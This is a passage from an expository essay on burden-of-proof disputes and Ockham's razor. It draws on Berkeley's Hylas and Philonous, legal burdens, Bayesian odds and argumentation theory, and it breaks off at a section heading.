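# Disputes over the burden of proof and Ockham's razor when neither side has proved its case

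## Two rules for disputes that evidence has not settled

The burden of proof is the obligation to support a position with reasons or evidence that meet some standard. Ockham's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, one should prefer the theory that posits less. People appeal to both when the evidence does not settle a question, as in arguments about God, the existence of matter, the relation of mind to brain, the minds of animals and near-death experiences. Opponents often each claim that the same rule favors them.

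The Irish philosopher George Berkeley's *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713; Project Gutenberg text) contains such a dispute. Hylas believes in matter and Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley, does not. Berkeley used "matter" to mean a substance that exists outside every mind and does not itself think or perceive. Near the end of the first dialogue, Philonous asks for a reason to believe in matter, and Hylas admits that he can find no good one. But he says that material things are at least possible, and that since he sees no absurdity in them he will keep believing in them "till you bring good reasons to the contrary". Philonous protests that Hylas now wants him to argue against matter, though another person would think that "the proof should lie on him who holds the affirmative".

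Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, cite the exchange as one example of a long-standing philosophical habit. They read the two men as agreeing that only one of them has to prove his case, but disagreeing about which one. If Hylas is right, belief in matter wins unless Philonous refutes it, whereas under the rule Philonous mentions, the denial of matter wins unless Hylas establishes that matter exists. This reading may be a little unfair to Philonous, who attributes the rule to "another" and drops it two sentences later ("to pass over all this") to argue instead that constantly changing ideas cannot be copies of things that stay the same.

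### Burdens, defaults and presumptions

Dare and Kingsbury hold that a person has the burden of proof if rationality requires her to give arguments or evidence for her position. Her burden is heavier than her opponent's if she needs better arguments or evidence. Two opponents can therefore have equal burdens. Burdens also differ in kind, depending on whether the obligation comes from what someone believes, what she asserts in a discussion, or the consequences of a mistake.

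The burden of proof is separate from the *standard of proof*, which is how strong the support has to be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim usually needs only enough evidence to show that it is more likely true than not. Two people can agree that the prosecutor must prove the case and still disagree about how strong the proof must be.

A *default position* is the view that supposedly stands if no side makes its case. For Hylas, the default is that matter exists. A dispute need not have a default. If both parties bear an equal burden and both fail to meet it, perhaps neither view stands.

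A *presumption* is a proposition that people treat as acceptable until someone gives sufficient reason against it. People can treat a proposition this way without believing it, as the presumption of innocence shows. According to Dare and Kingsbury, the law acts as if the accused were innocent without taking a position on whether that is so. They describe the case of Chris Fowlie, the president of a New Zealand organisation for marijuana law reform, who was charged with possession after police found marijuana in his pocket. The court held that the search had been unreasonable, excluded the evidence, and dismissed the charge. Fowlie was still presumed innocent when the case ended, although nobody in the courtroom had to believe that his pocket had been empty.

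To *beg the question* is to rely on a premise that an opponent would accept only if they already accepted the conclusion. Hylas does this in the second conversation, which IntraText also reproduces. When Philonous again asks him for a reason, he answers that we cannot hold that things are real without supposing that matter exists. But Philonous has never agreed that being real means existing outside all minds. He says his glove is real because he sees it, feels it and wears it. Only someone who already thought that real things were material would grant Hylas's premise.

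### Unproved, disproved and undecided

People in a dispute often fail to distinguish between an unproved claim, a disproved claim, and a claim on which someone suspends judgement.

A claim is unproved when the support for it falls short of the standard of proof, and disproved when the case against it meets that standard. An unproved claim may still be true, or even probable. Someone suspends judgement when they have considered a claim and neither believe nor disbelieve it. Lack of proof does not by itself produce this attitude, since people reasonably believe many things they could not prove in court. Logic textbooks use the term "argument from ignorance" for inferring that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Hylas comes close to the second inference when he bases his belief in matter on the mere possibility that it exists.

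Hylas complains that Philonous is always pressing him for reasons to believe, and asks what reasons there are *not* to believe. Philonous answers that seeing no reason to believe in a thing is reason enough not to believe in it. This answer is also ambiguous, because "not believing" could mean having no belief either way or believing that the thing does not exist. One of the main disputes about the burden of proof is whether a lack of reasons can justify the second, stronger attitude as well as the first.

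Elsewhere Berkeley is careful to distinguish having no reason to believe in matter from having disproved it. Late in the second conversation, Hylas grants that matter is "highly improbable" but cannot see that it is impossible. Philonous replies that mere possibility gives matter no better claim to existence than a centaur has, and then argues that matter is impossible anyway, because the notion of it contradicts itself. In the third conversation, he gives two separate grounds for rejecting matter, that the notion is inconsistent and that he has no reason to believe in it. Only the first, if he could establish it, would disprove the existence of matter, since the second alone would leave it unproved.

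Philonous denies that matter exists and does not claim to be suspending judgement. In the first dialogue, he and Hylas agree that to doubt is to hang between the two sides of a question (in the modernised English of Early Modern Texts), so a person who denies something is no more in doubt than a person who affirms it with equal assurance. Philonous rejects the name of sceptic on this ground, since for all Hylas knows, he is as sure that matter does not exist as Hylas is that it does.

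### The razor and its wording

Berkeley also argues from economy. In the second conversation, Philonous considers the theory that people perceive things through a union with God's own substance, while a material world also exists. On that theory, the material world serves no purpose. Philonous observes that a scientific hypothesis is open to objection if it supposes nature to "make something in vain", or to do in a roundabout way what it could have done more simply. He then asks what one should think of a hypothesis on which the whole material world is in vain.

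This kind of reasoning is now called Ockham's razor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* states that, other things being equal, it is rational to prefer the more parsimonious of two theories. A theory is parsimonious if accepting it commits one to the existence of little, though philosophers disagree about whether to count individual things or kinds of thing, and about what role the simplicity of laws plays.

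The razor favors the theory that posits less only when other things are equal. Suppose a detective finds two sets of footprints under a window and proposes a single burglar. This theory posits less than its two-burglar rival, but it leaves one set of prints unexplained. Other things are therefore not equal, and the razor gives no reason to prefer the single-burglar theory.

William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English theologian, wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity" (quoted in Sober 2026, *Ockham's Razor*). The better-known slogan, that one must not multiply entities beyond necessity, appears nowhere in his texts, according to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*. Its classic Latin wording goes back to John Punch, a seventeenth-century Irish Franciscan. Punch called it a common axiom of the scholastics, the philosophers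 of medieval universities and their successors, and did not credit Ockham with it.

The idea is much older than either man. Aristotle ranked a demonstration from fewer postulates above one from more, other things being equal. Medieval writers also took from him the maxim that nature does nothing in vain, which Isaac Newton repeated in the rules of reasoning he added to the second edition of his *Principia* in 1713. Sober points out that the maxim's meaning had changed by then, from a claim about the natures of kinds of thing, such as the tiger's nature to have features that are good for tigers, to a claim about the whole universe.

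In his fullest statement of the razor, Ockham says that nothing should be posited without a reason unless it is self-evident, known by experience or proved by Scripture. The 2015 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham* held that the razor never permits anyone to *deny* that a thing exists. At most it permits people to refrain from positing the thing, because human beings cannot be sure what is necessary. Ockham also thought that God alone exists necessarily and that the whole of creation might not have existed, so the fact that a created thing is unnecessary is no sign that it doesn't exist. The current version is more restrained and describes the razor as a cautionary principle about which claims to endorse. Both versions agree that Ockham did not use it to reject universals, general entities such as catness that many of his contemporaries believed existed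 over and above individual cats. He thought the leading theories of universals were incoherent, which is a different and stronger complaint than that there is no reason to believe in them. Philonous's charge that matter involves a contradiction is likewise stronger than his remark that he sees no reason to believe in it.

Later users of the razor were less cautious. In the eighteenth century, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier argued that if chemists could explain everything without phlogiston, a substance they had believed escaped from burning things, it was "infinitely likely" that phlogiston did not exist. Sober distinguishes two versions of the razor that apply when A alone can explain an event. A person who uses the *razor of silence* does not go on to assert B, which leaves B unproved. A person who uses the *razor of denial* takes A's sufficiency as a reason to reject B, and so prefers "A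 and not B" to "A and B".

### Evidence and prior odds

Probability theory makes it possible to say more exactly what it is for evidence to leave a question open. Bayes's theorem relates the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence comes in to its probability before. For a single hypothesis H and evidence E it reads:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. If one writes the equation out for each of two rival hypotheses and divides one by the other, P(E) cancels, which is convenient because it is often the hardest term to estimate. What remains is the odds form:

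P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The *prior probability* P(H₁) is how probable the hypothesis H₁ is before one counts the evidence E. The *likelihood* P(E | H₁) is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. The *Bayes factor* is the likelihood on one hypothesis divided by the likelihood on its rival.

Suppose a desk lamp will not light, and the cause is either a blown fuse in the plug or a blown bulb, but not both. Bulbs have failed six times as often as fuses in this house, so the prior odds of fuse to bulb are 1 to 6. A broken filament often rattles, so the owner shakes the bulb, and hears nothing. If a blown bulb makes no noise 30 per cent of the time and a working one 90 per cent of the time, the Bayes factor in favour of the fuse is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and the posterior odds are 1/6 × 3 = 1/2. The silence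 is evidence for the fuse because it raises the probability that the fuse has blown from one in seven to one in three, but the bulb is still the more likely cause.

The lamp would certainly be dark under either hypothesis, so its darkness has a Bayes factor of 1 and leaves the odds at 1 to 6. Someone who had started with odds of 6 to 1 would also have kept them.

Hylas makes this kind of concession in the second conversation, when he grants that people might perceive everything exactly as they do now even if there were no matter in the world. In terms of odds, everything anyone sees or touches is as likely without matter as with it. If he is right, no experience will change either man's initial view. Philosophers of science call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the data fit more than one theory.

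When the Bayes factor is at or near 1, any difference in probability between the theories has to come from their priors, and some defenders of Ockham's razor hold that the simpler theory deserves the higher prior. The razor's "other things being equal" clause limits it to roughly these cases. The biologist Kent Holsinger, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on simplicity, concluded that the razor's domain must be very limited because rival hypotheses seldom explain the same facts equally well.

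The burden of proof comes in after Bayes's theorem has given the odds, when somebody has to decide what to do with them. Suppose the owner of the lamp wants to be 90 per cent sure before accepting either diagnosis. After the shake test, the probability is about 67 per cent for the bulb and 33 per cent for the fuse, so neither diagnosis meets the standard. A rule such as "assume it is the bulb unless someone shows otherwise" would then settle which one to accept. If the owner had opened the plug and found the fuse wire melted, the fuse would have easily passed 90 per cent, and the default would not have mattered.

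Philosophers often use the two rules in the same argument. Materialists, who hold that the mind is physical, use the razor against dualists, who add a separate category of mental things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such appeals seem intended more to shift the burden of proof onto those who posit the additional things than to refute their theory.

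## What a burden of proof requires, and what follows when nobody meets it

Anyone who uses the razor to shift the burden of proof onto dualists assumes that the burden can move from one party to another. But people use the phrase "burden of proof" for several different obligations, and only some of them can move. People also disagree about what should happen to a view when its supporters fail to meet their burden.

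### Kinds of burden

In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor distinguish three burdens in legal disputes, those of production and persuasion and a tactical burden, and warn that legal scholars describe them in different ways. On the usual account, a party with the *burden of production* has to bring enough evidence on an issue for the court to consider it at all. A party with the *burden of persuasion* has to convince the judge or jury to the required standard by the end of the trial, and loses the issue if they remain undecided. The law assigns these two burdens, whereas a *tactical burden* arises from a party's own judgment that she will probably lose an issue unless she brings more evidence.

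The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different parties. In many common-law countries, a defendant who claims self-defence must produce some evidence of it, but the prosecution must then persuade the jury that she was not defending herself.

Argumentation theorists, including Prakken's collaborator Douglas Walton, make a similar distinction for discussions in general. The parties settle a *global* burden when the discussion opens, and it lasts until the end. *Local* burdens arise during the discussion as the parties make and answer particular arguments.

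All of these are obligations to show something to somebody. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, call them *dialectical burdens* and contrast them with *attitudinal burdens*. A person has a dialectical burden if she must provide evidence at some stage of a discussion, and an attitudinal burden if she must have sufficient evidence for what she believes. The paper compares the difference to visa rules. A foreign visitor to the United States must have a visa the whole time she is there, but only has to show it now and then, at Newark airport for example.

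Either burden can exist without the other. Someone convinced he is in pain needs grounds for thinking so even if nobody asks. A barrister may have to argue for a claim she does not believe.

Aijaz and colleagues use an example to show which burdens can shift. A drill sergeant insists that a recruit is not in pain. The recruit owes him a reason to think otherwise, and gives one by pointing out that a girder has just fallen on the recruit's own body. This discharges the recruit's dialectical burden, or at least lightens it, and if the sergeant persists, the sergeant then owes a reason. The recruit's attitudinal burden, the requirement to have sufficient evidence for his belief, does not shift. It applies both before and after he speaks, just as a traveller who gets a visa is still required to have one. He also cannot pass it to the sergeant, who has a separate requirement to meet for his own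 belief.

Suppose the recruit then sues the builder who dropped the girder. The recruit meets his burden of production by giving the court an X-ray and a witness statement. The builder will now probably lose unless he answers, so the tactical burden has moved to him. But the recruit keeps the burden of persuasion throughout, and meets it only if the judge finds at the end that his claim is more likely true than not. So a speaker who says mid-argument that the burden has shifted can be right about the tactical or local burden even though the global burden has not moved.

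Burdens also differ in weight. Aijaz and colleagues hold that the weight of an attitudinal burden depends only on how strict the standard of proof is, while the weight of a dialectical burden also depends on how pressing the obligation is and how much work it takes to meet. Two prosecutors may both have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the one who already has conclusive evidence has a lighter dialectical burden than the one who alleges a poison that takes twenty years to act.

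### What failure costs

The phrase "burden of proof" comes from legal proceedings. Cargile points out in *On the Burden of Proof* that in court, a judge decided which claims needed proving and who had to prove them, and the judge or jury could also decide what followed if that party failed. Nobody has this authority in a philosophical argument, so it is unclear what a party loses by failing. Cargile considers two penalties: everybody must then assume the opposite of the unproved claim, or, less severely, nobody may assume the claim.

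The harsher penalty leads to trouble as soon as both sides have a burden. Let one party hold p and the other not-p, and suppose that neither proves its case:

- p is unproved, so everyone must assume not-p.
- not-p is unproved, so everyone must assume p.

When neither side proves its case, the harsher penalty, which treats an unproved claim as false, leads to a contradiction. After shaking the bulb, the owner of the dark lamp had not met his standard of proof for either diagnosis. Exactly one of the two, the bulb or the fuse, had blown, so he would have to assume that it was the fuse, because he had not proved that it was the bulb, and also that it was the bulb, because he had not proved that it was the fuse.

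Under the milder penalty, he may not assume either diagnosis. This is consistent, and both sides of a dispute can fail in the same way at the same time. He can still think the bulb is twice as likely as the fuse to be at fault, and buy a new bulb before he opens the plug, because he has lost only the right to treat the matter as settled.

Someone who wants to win by default therefore needs the harsher penalty, and can apply it without contradiction only if the opponent alone bears the burden. When there are more than two views, even that is not enough to avoid contradiction. If one of three people on an island must have committed a murder and nobody can prove which, assuming that each unproved accusation is false would mean that no one did it.

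In an answer on the website AskPhilosophers about how to assign the burden, Heck (2013) doubts that any conclusion of this kind follows in philosophy. People often end an argument by saying that their opponents had the burden and failed to meet it, so it is reasonable to believe their own view instead. Heck knows of no reasonable way to tell who ought to have the burden, and is not sure what is supposed to follow from having it. The milder penalty gives a modest answer to the second worry, but it does not settle the argument in either side's favor.

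### The presumption of innocence

Criminal trials appear to use the harsher penalty. If the prosecution fails to prove its case, the court must acquit, even if nobody has produced any evidence of innocence. This creates no contradiction, because the defendant does not have to prove her innocence.

But an acquittal decides what the court will do to the defendant. A juror who votes to acquit may still think she is probably guilty. Someone acquitted of an assault can later lose a civil suit over the same act, because the civil court requires less proof. The philosopher Juha Räikkä describes the innocence of the accused as something it is reasonable to presume true. Dare and Kingsbury think this is misleading because, as Fowlie's case illustrated, courts treat the accused as innocent without holding that she is. On their account, when the prosecution fails, the harsher penalty applies to action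 and only the milder one to belief.

In *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, Bodlović (2020) classes the presumption of innocence as a *practical presumption*. People act on such a presumption when they have to decide soon, the evidence is uncertain, and wrongly acting on it would do less harm than wrongly acting on the alternative. He contrasts it with a *cognitive presumption*, a proposition that the available evidence makes most plausible, such as that the Earth is a globe. A practical presumption need not have evidence behind it from the start, and if nobody rebuts it, that gives no new reason to believe it.

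Many theorists of criminal law deny that the presumption of innocence is a presumption. They use the word for a rule of evidence under which a court must infer one fact from proof of another, such as a man's death from proof that he has been missing for seven years. The presumption of innocence does not fit this definition, because nobody has to prove anything before a defendant counts as innocent. *Putting the ‘presumption’ back in the ‘presumption of innocence’* defends the traditional name by drawing on Bodlović and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose wider notion of a presumption does not require this form.

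### The case for equal burdens

Dare and Kingsbury suspect that philosophers have modelled all reasoned argument on trials and debates. They argue against this in the following steps.

1. It is legitimate to give one side a heavier burden only if this helps a practice to achieve its aim.
2. Criminal trials and formal debates do not aim mainly at truth, and unequal burdens serve the aims they do have.
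3. Philosophy and science aim at truth.
4. Unequal burdens do not, in general, help people to find the truth.
5. So in philosophy and science, with some exceptions, everyone owes reasons alike.

Formal debate is the easiest case. Under the Auckland Debating Association's guidelines, adjudicators should let an argument stand, however weak, until the other team rebuts it, and should not penalise an error of fact unless the other team points it out. These rules make sense for comparing debaters, but someone trying to answer the question under debate would count the error no matter who noticed it.

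The legal example is more open to challenge, because many lawyers believe that a contest between two partisan sides is a good way to discover the truth. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the greatest engine ever invented for discovering it. Dare and Kingsbury answer with the trial that followed the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire, in which women had jumped from the windows because the doors were locked. The owners' lawyer, Max Steuer, won an acquittal by destroying the credibility of a key witness, though on their account no one seriously doubted that the prosecution had the facts right. One bad acquittal does not show that adversarial trials find the truth less often than some other kind of trial would. Cases like Fowlie's support their view better, because in them a judge excludes evidence that would help to establish what happened. Judges care about the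 truth, but they will give up some of it to protect people's rights. Dare and Kingsbury make a similar point about safety, where one kind of error does much more harm than the other.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that science aims at theories that fit what people can observe, rather than at truth. Dare and Kingsbury reply that one can replace "truth" with whatever aim such a philosopher prefers, because he still expects scientists to respond to evidence and argument. They give up only on radical social constructivists, who think science and philosophy aim at consensus by any means that will secure it.

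Dare and Kingsbury also claim that unequal burdens do not help people find the truth, mainly because a default view escapes the scrutiny that its rivals get, so its errors can last longer. They consider the objection that people sometimes judge better with less evidence. In the 1970s many orchestras began to audition players behind a screen, and the proportion of women in the top five American orchestras rose from 5 per cent in 1970 to 25 per cent in 1990. The economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse attribute between a quarter and just under half of that rise to the change in auditions. Dare and Kingsbury agree that the screens helped orchestras find the best players. But unlike an unequal burden of proof, which requires more of one side, a screen hides the same information about every candidate.

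#### The bacterium and the ulcer

Their main scientific example is the discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess acid caused them, and treated patients with bland diets, antacids and, later, acid-reducing drugs. In 1983 two Australians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began to report a link with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. In one study, Marshall had found the bacterium only in people with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and in every participant with a duodenal ulcer. He submitted the result to the 1983 meeting of the Australian Gastroenterology Society, which rejected it along with seven of the other 66 submissions. He later swallowed a mixture containing the bacteria to give himself gastritis.

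In 1988 Marshall and Warren compared antibiotics with the standard treatment in a double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment. According to Dare and Kingsbury, the trial clearly demonstrated the bacterium's role in ulcers. The US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury conclude that doctors had treated "no acid, no ulcer" as a default position and placed too heavy a burden of proof on the bacterial theory.

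Kimball Atwood pointed out in *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2004 that doctors already had a safe treatment for ulcers, acid blockers, which healed about 95 per cent of patients after several weeks, though this figure doesn't show how often the ulcers came back. The first antibiotics had side effects, some of which resembled the symptoms of an ulcer. On this view, it may have been right to demand more evidence before changing the treatment, as in other questions of safety. But Atwood's point concerns what doctors should have prescribed. A doctor in 1988 could have accepted that a bacterium caused most ulcers and kept prescribing acid blockers until a gentler antibiotic came along, so the safety of the old treatment does not excuse dismissing the new theory of the cause.

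#### Consensus as work already done

Scientists often say that a new theory must carry a heavier burden of proof than an established one. Dare and Kingsbury think both must meet the same standard and the new theory's burden only looks heavier. Supporters of the established theory can point to evidence that other people have already gathered and tested, while supporters of the new one still have to gather and test theirs.

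The odds form of Bayes's theorem shows how this can happen. Suppose scientists accept a theory when its probability reaches 90 per cent, which is odds of 9 to 1. If past evidence has left a new theory with a probability of 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, its supporters need evidence with a Bayes factor of 891, because 1/99 × 891 = 9. A theory that began at even odds would need a Bayes factor of only 9 to meet the same standard.

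This makes the ulcer case harder to judge than Dare and Kingsbury allow. Treatments that reduced acid healed ulcers, which is some evidence that acid was involved. It is hard to tell from outside whether a doctor who rejected the bacterial theory in 1983 was setting an unfair standard or applying a fair one after giving the old evidence too much weight.

Dare and Kingsbury add that a consensus is only shorthand for the evidence that produced it, and is not itself evidence. That seems too strong for people who cannot check the underlying studies. If most experts have examined a question competently and agree, a layperson has some reason to think they are right.

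#### Exceptions

They allow two exceptions to equal burdens where truth is the aim, arguing that inequality in these cases helps to bring out the truth. Under the rule of *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware", the buyer of a used car has to find out what is wrong with it. The seller knows the car better but has a motive to hide its faults, while the buyer has a motive to discover them. With income tax, the burden falls on the person who has the information. In New Zealand and most other places, taxpayers must prove what they earned, and if they do not, the tax office's figure stands.

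The tax rule shows that the harsher penalty can be useful. The tax office cannot work out a man's earnings from his failure to file a return, but he has a reason to produce his records because he knows that its estimate will stand if he does not. Because the penalty works as an incentive, it would do little in a dispute where neither side is withholding anything, such as the one between Hylas and Philonous.

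In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) also doubts that philosophers can borrow from the courts. He examines rules that assign the burden by the form of a claim, by how strongly people believe it, or by the consequences of error, and finds that none helps philosophers.

### Having reasons and giving them

Aijaz and colleagues reply that Dare and Kingsbury are right about attitudinal burdens but wrong about dialectical ones. When people care only about whether p is true, they should believe it in proportion to the evidence. Evidence that raises the probability of p lowers the probability of not-p by the same amount. Aijaz and colleagues infer that p and not-p must be held to the same standard of proof.

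The arithmetic alone does not establish their conclusion, because somebody could accept p only at 90 per cent and accept not-p at 60 per cent without ever having to accept both. They rule this out with the further point that, when the only aim is truth, neither kind of mistake is worse than the other, so there is no reason for the two thresholds to differ.

Dialectical burdens are different because people have limited time. A group working on some detail of astronomy can assume that the Earth is an oblate spheroid, a slightly flattened ball. People who believe this and people who deny it need evidence that meets the same standard. But going through Newton's arguments whenever the shape of the Earth came up would waste everyone's time, so the person who doubts the claim should argue first. Aijaz and colleagues think such unequal dialectical burdens are common, even where truth is the only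 aim.

It is unclear how much of this Dare and Kingsbury need to deny. Aijaz and colleagues say that the pair "almost certainly" have attitudinal burdens in mind. But Dare and Kingsbury define a burden as a requirement to argue or provide evidence, and they grant that it may pass from one person to another during a dialogue, which an attitudinal burden cannot do. Part of the disagreement is about words. Aijaz and colleagues call a burden lighter if it takes less work to meet, whereas Dare and Kingsbury would say that an established theory has an equal burden that its supporters can meet more easily. The remaining question is whether a speaker may ever stay silent when someone challenges a claim without giving any reason to doubt it.

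A belief also gains little support from the fact that its holder doesn't have to defend it in a debate. If a normally reliable man says it is raining after a careless glance out of the window, the burden of proof may fall on a listener who doubts him, but the man could still lack sufficient evidence for what he said.

### Whether a presumption excuses anyone from arguing

Rescorla (2009), in *Shifting the Burden of Proof?*, distinguishes *dialectical foundationalists*, who think that some assertions need no defence against a bare challenge, from *dialectical egalitarians*, who think that every assertion needs a defence if challenged. Rescorla takes a broadly egalitarian position.

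Everyday conversation seems to count against his view. If he introduced himself at a party as Michael and a stranger demanded that he justify the claim, he would decline. In a passage quoted by Aijaz and colleagues, he accepts this but denies that it shows anything about the burden of proof. He says he would be refusing to enter into reasoned discourse, and that this no more breaks the rules of discourse than refusing to play chess breaks the rules of chess. Aijaz and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether we say he declined to argue or had no significant burden.

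Refusing to defend a position affects who can claim victory. According to Rescorla, a philosopher who refuses to defend the existence of matter has left the argument, so he has not won it by default.

Rescorla also considers someone who challenges the statement "I have a physical body". The challenger takes on a *burden of explanation*. He must make clear which premises he would accept, because otherwise the speaker has little to argue from. Rescorla says that the speaker must still defend her statement, so the obligation expands to include them both rather than shifting to the challenger. Aijaz and colleagues agree that her obligation persists, but think it very light in any ordinary conversation until the challenger has explained himself.

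In *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, Rescorla combines his egalitarian view of dialogue with a foundationalist view of justification, which holds that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. A person could therefore be justified in believing that she has a body without an argument for it, but she would still have to give one if she chose to debate it. Aijaz and colleagues take nearly the opposite position, that the requirements on belief are equal and those on discussion are unequal.

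The pianist Edward Steuermann once met a man who had written an essay to prove that nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. When Steuermann said that he did so himself, the man accused him of lying. Aijaz and colleagues think that what Steuermann owes in reply depends on whom the discussion is meant to bring to agreement. Onlookers can take Steuermann's word, since he is an authority on his own playing, and ignore the accusation. If the aim is for Steuermann and his accuser to reach the truth together, Steuermann has to offer some evidence, which he could easily do with a piano in the room. Two philosophers trying to settle a disagreement with each other are closer to this second case.

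Bodlović agrees that presumptions favor one side but asks less of the other side. He imagines Diane, who says that the Earth is a globe, and Steve, a member of the Flat Earth Society who disagrees. On the standard account, Steve must now argue against her, which for Bodlović means giving reasons that Diane accepts or is likely to accept. Bodlović thinks that at this point Steve may instead explain his position, for example by saying that the government fabricated the evidence. This will not persuade Diane, but it tells her why he disagrees, so she can respond to his reasoning. She could reply that a government capable of faking evidence for a round Earth could equally have invented the flat-Earth movement as a distraction, so Steve's own premise gives him no reason to prefer a flat Earth.

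Bodlović asks for more when somebody rejects a practical presumption. Mark and Alice want to go to a party unless John will be there, and they have agreed to stay at home if they cannot find out. Their train is about to leave. If Alice says that the tea leaves show John will not come, she has explained why she wants to go, but Mark does not believe in tea leaves, so they still do not know and will stay at home. She would do better to phone John. Bodlović therefore permits explanations in such cases but strongly recommends arguments. In *On the strength of presumptions*, he adds that a stronger presumption makes the opposite harder to prove only if the presumption is practical.

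On Bodlović's account, a presumption only partly excuses its supporter from arguing. Diane does not have to argue that the Earth is a globe, but she still has to produce objections to Steve's view that it is a disc. She is also excused only while her view is the more plausible one. If Steve undermined the scientific evidence until the two views were equally plausible, he would not have won, but Diane, like Steve, would then have to argue for her view. So when the evidence leaves two views equally plausible, neither is a cognitive presumption, and both parties owe arguments that neither may be able to give. They could still use a practical presumption to decide how to act in the meantime.

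Opponents may disagree about whether the evidence has reached that point. Prakken, Reed and Walton (2005), in *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof*, argue that whether a burden has shifted can itself be disputed, and they extend the rules of a formal dialogue game so that players can argue about it. They find that such arguments are often really about the exact form of the rules the players have been relying on.

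## Rules for deciding who bears the burden

People who disagree about who bears the burden of proof usually appeal to a rule for assigning it. Most of these rules are based on the form of a claim, how plausible it already is, or how bad it would be to be wrong about it.

### The form of the claim

The oldest rule is that whoever asserts must prove. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002), a paper on how people judge arguments, traces it to Roman law, under which the accuser had to state and support his case before the defendant answered. The rule works well when one person makes a claim and the other only doubts it. If someone says that journalists get more subjective every day and a friend asks why, only the speaker has a claim to defend.

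In many disputes, though, both sides make a claim, as when one person says smoking is bad for your health and the other says it isn't. The paper calls this a mixed dispute and holds that each party must defend their own claim, although they still have to agree on who goes first. On the egalitarian view of assertion, as Rhode (2017) describes it, a party who cannot support a challenged claim has to retract it. If both parties to a mixed dispute fail to support their claims, neither wins by default.

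Accusations are a harder case for the rule that whoever asserts something must prove it. If Anita says that Robert cheated on her and he denies it, his denial is also an assertion, but he has almost no way to prove it. The paper excuses him from proving it for this reason, so the exception depends on who can get the evidence, not on who asserted what.

The researchers also asked 70 Dutch high school students to rate the last remark in each of 32 short dialogues, from 1 for very unreasonable to 7 for very reasonable. In some dialogues, a speaker refused to defend their own position and told the other person to prove theirs. The students thought this unreasonable, except when the speaker was answering an accusation. They were a little more lenient when the speaker was defending a common opinion or an existing policy, such as the current speed limit. So they mostly followed the assertion rule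 but also gave some weight to custom.

People also tend to place the burden on whoever speaks first. For *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof*, Bailenson and Rips (1997) wrote nine short arguments on subjects such as abortion, in which two speakers took turns to make three statements each. Each argument had two versions, which used the same statements but differed in whether the speaker in favour or the speaker against began. Forty-eight people read the arguments and said which speaker had "got more to do" to prove himself correct. They picked the first speaker 58 per cent of the time. The content of the statements does not explain this, because other people who read them singly, in shuffled order, found the two speakers' statements about equally convincing (3.96 against 3.80 on a seven-point scale).

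That is a modest departure from an even split, though too large to put down to chance. But it describes what people do, and as Dare and Kingsbury point out, people can put the burden in the wrong place. There is little reason to adopt "whoever speaks first" as a rule for placing it. If Ted says that abortion should be legal and Ron disagrees, the rule gives Ted more of the burden, but if Ron had spoken first, he would have borne more of it on the same evidence. A person who raises a subject takes up other people's time, which may be a reason for them to argue first but doesn't settle who bears the burden. An earlier experiment by the same two psychologists, *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof* (1996), found that readers sometimes placed a lighter burden on a speaker who ended with a challenge such as "What's your evidence?", even though the challenge itself offers no evidence.

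#### Positive claims

Philonous mentioned the rule that the burden lies on whoever holds the affirmative, and critics of the paranormal often repeat it. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, are such critics themselves, but they reject this rule because logic lets anyone turn a positive claim into a negative one and back again:

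- "Some x is F" is equivalent to "not every x is non-F".
- "No x is F" is equivalent to "every x is non-F".

If the burden of proof depended on whether a claim was worded affirmatively or negatively, either side could get rid of it by rephrasing. "Some swan is black" means the same as "not every swan is non-black" (∃x Fx ≡ ¬∀x ¬Fx). A denial can also be worded affirmatively (¬∃x Fx ≡ ∀x ¬Fx). Philonous denies that matter exists, but he could say instead that everything there is either perceives or exists in a mind. The evidence is the same under both wordings.

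The rule that whoever makes the positive claim bears the burden becomes definite, but gives wrong answers, if a positive claim is one that adds something to the list of what exists. "There are black swans" is then positive however one words it. But so is the claim in Pigliucci and Boudry's example, that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in their camps. The evidence for that claim is so strong that anyone who denies it, not the historians who make it, has to do the arguing.

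A better reply is that positive claims are easier to prove. One black swan proves that black swans exist, but proving that there are none means looking everywhere. The psychologist Terence Hines, whom Pigliucci and Boudry quote, says that "it is often impossible to disprove even a clearly ridiculous claim". To prove that no alien spaceship ever lands on Earth, people would have to watch the planet's whole surface all the time. But the difficulty comes from the size of the search, not from the claim being negative. Pigliucci and Boudry could prove that they do not have a million dollars in their pockets just by emptying them.

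In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) describes a woman who claims compensation from a dry cleaner for a lost dress but has lost the receipt. The judge finds for the cleaner. That seems right, probably because a customer can keep a receipt, while a cleaner can hardly prove that a dress never arrived. The woman also makes the positive claim, but that is less likely to be the reason. The difficulty of proving a denial is a good reason not to demand proof from the person who makes it, but it does not make the denial more likely to be true.

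#### Claims that something is impossible

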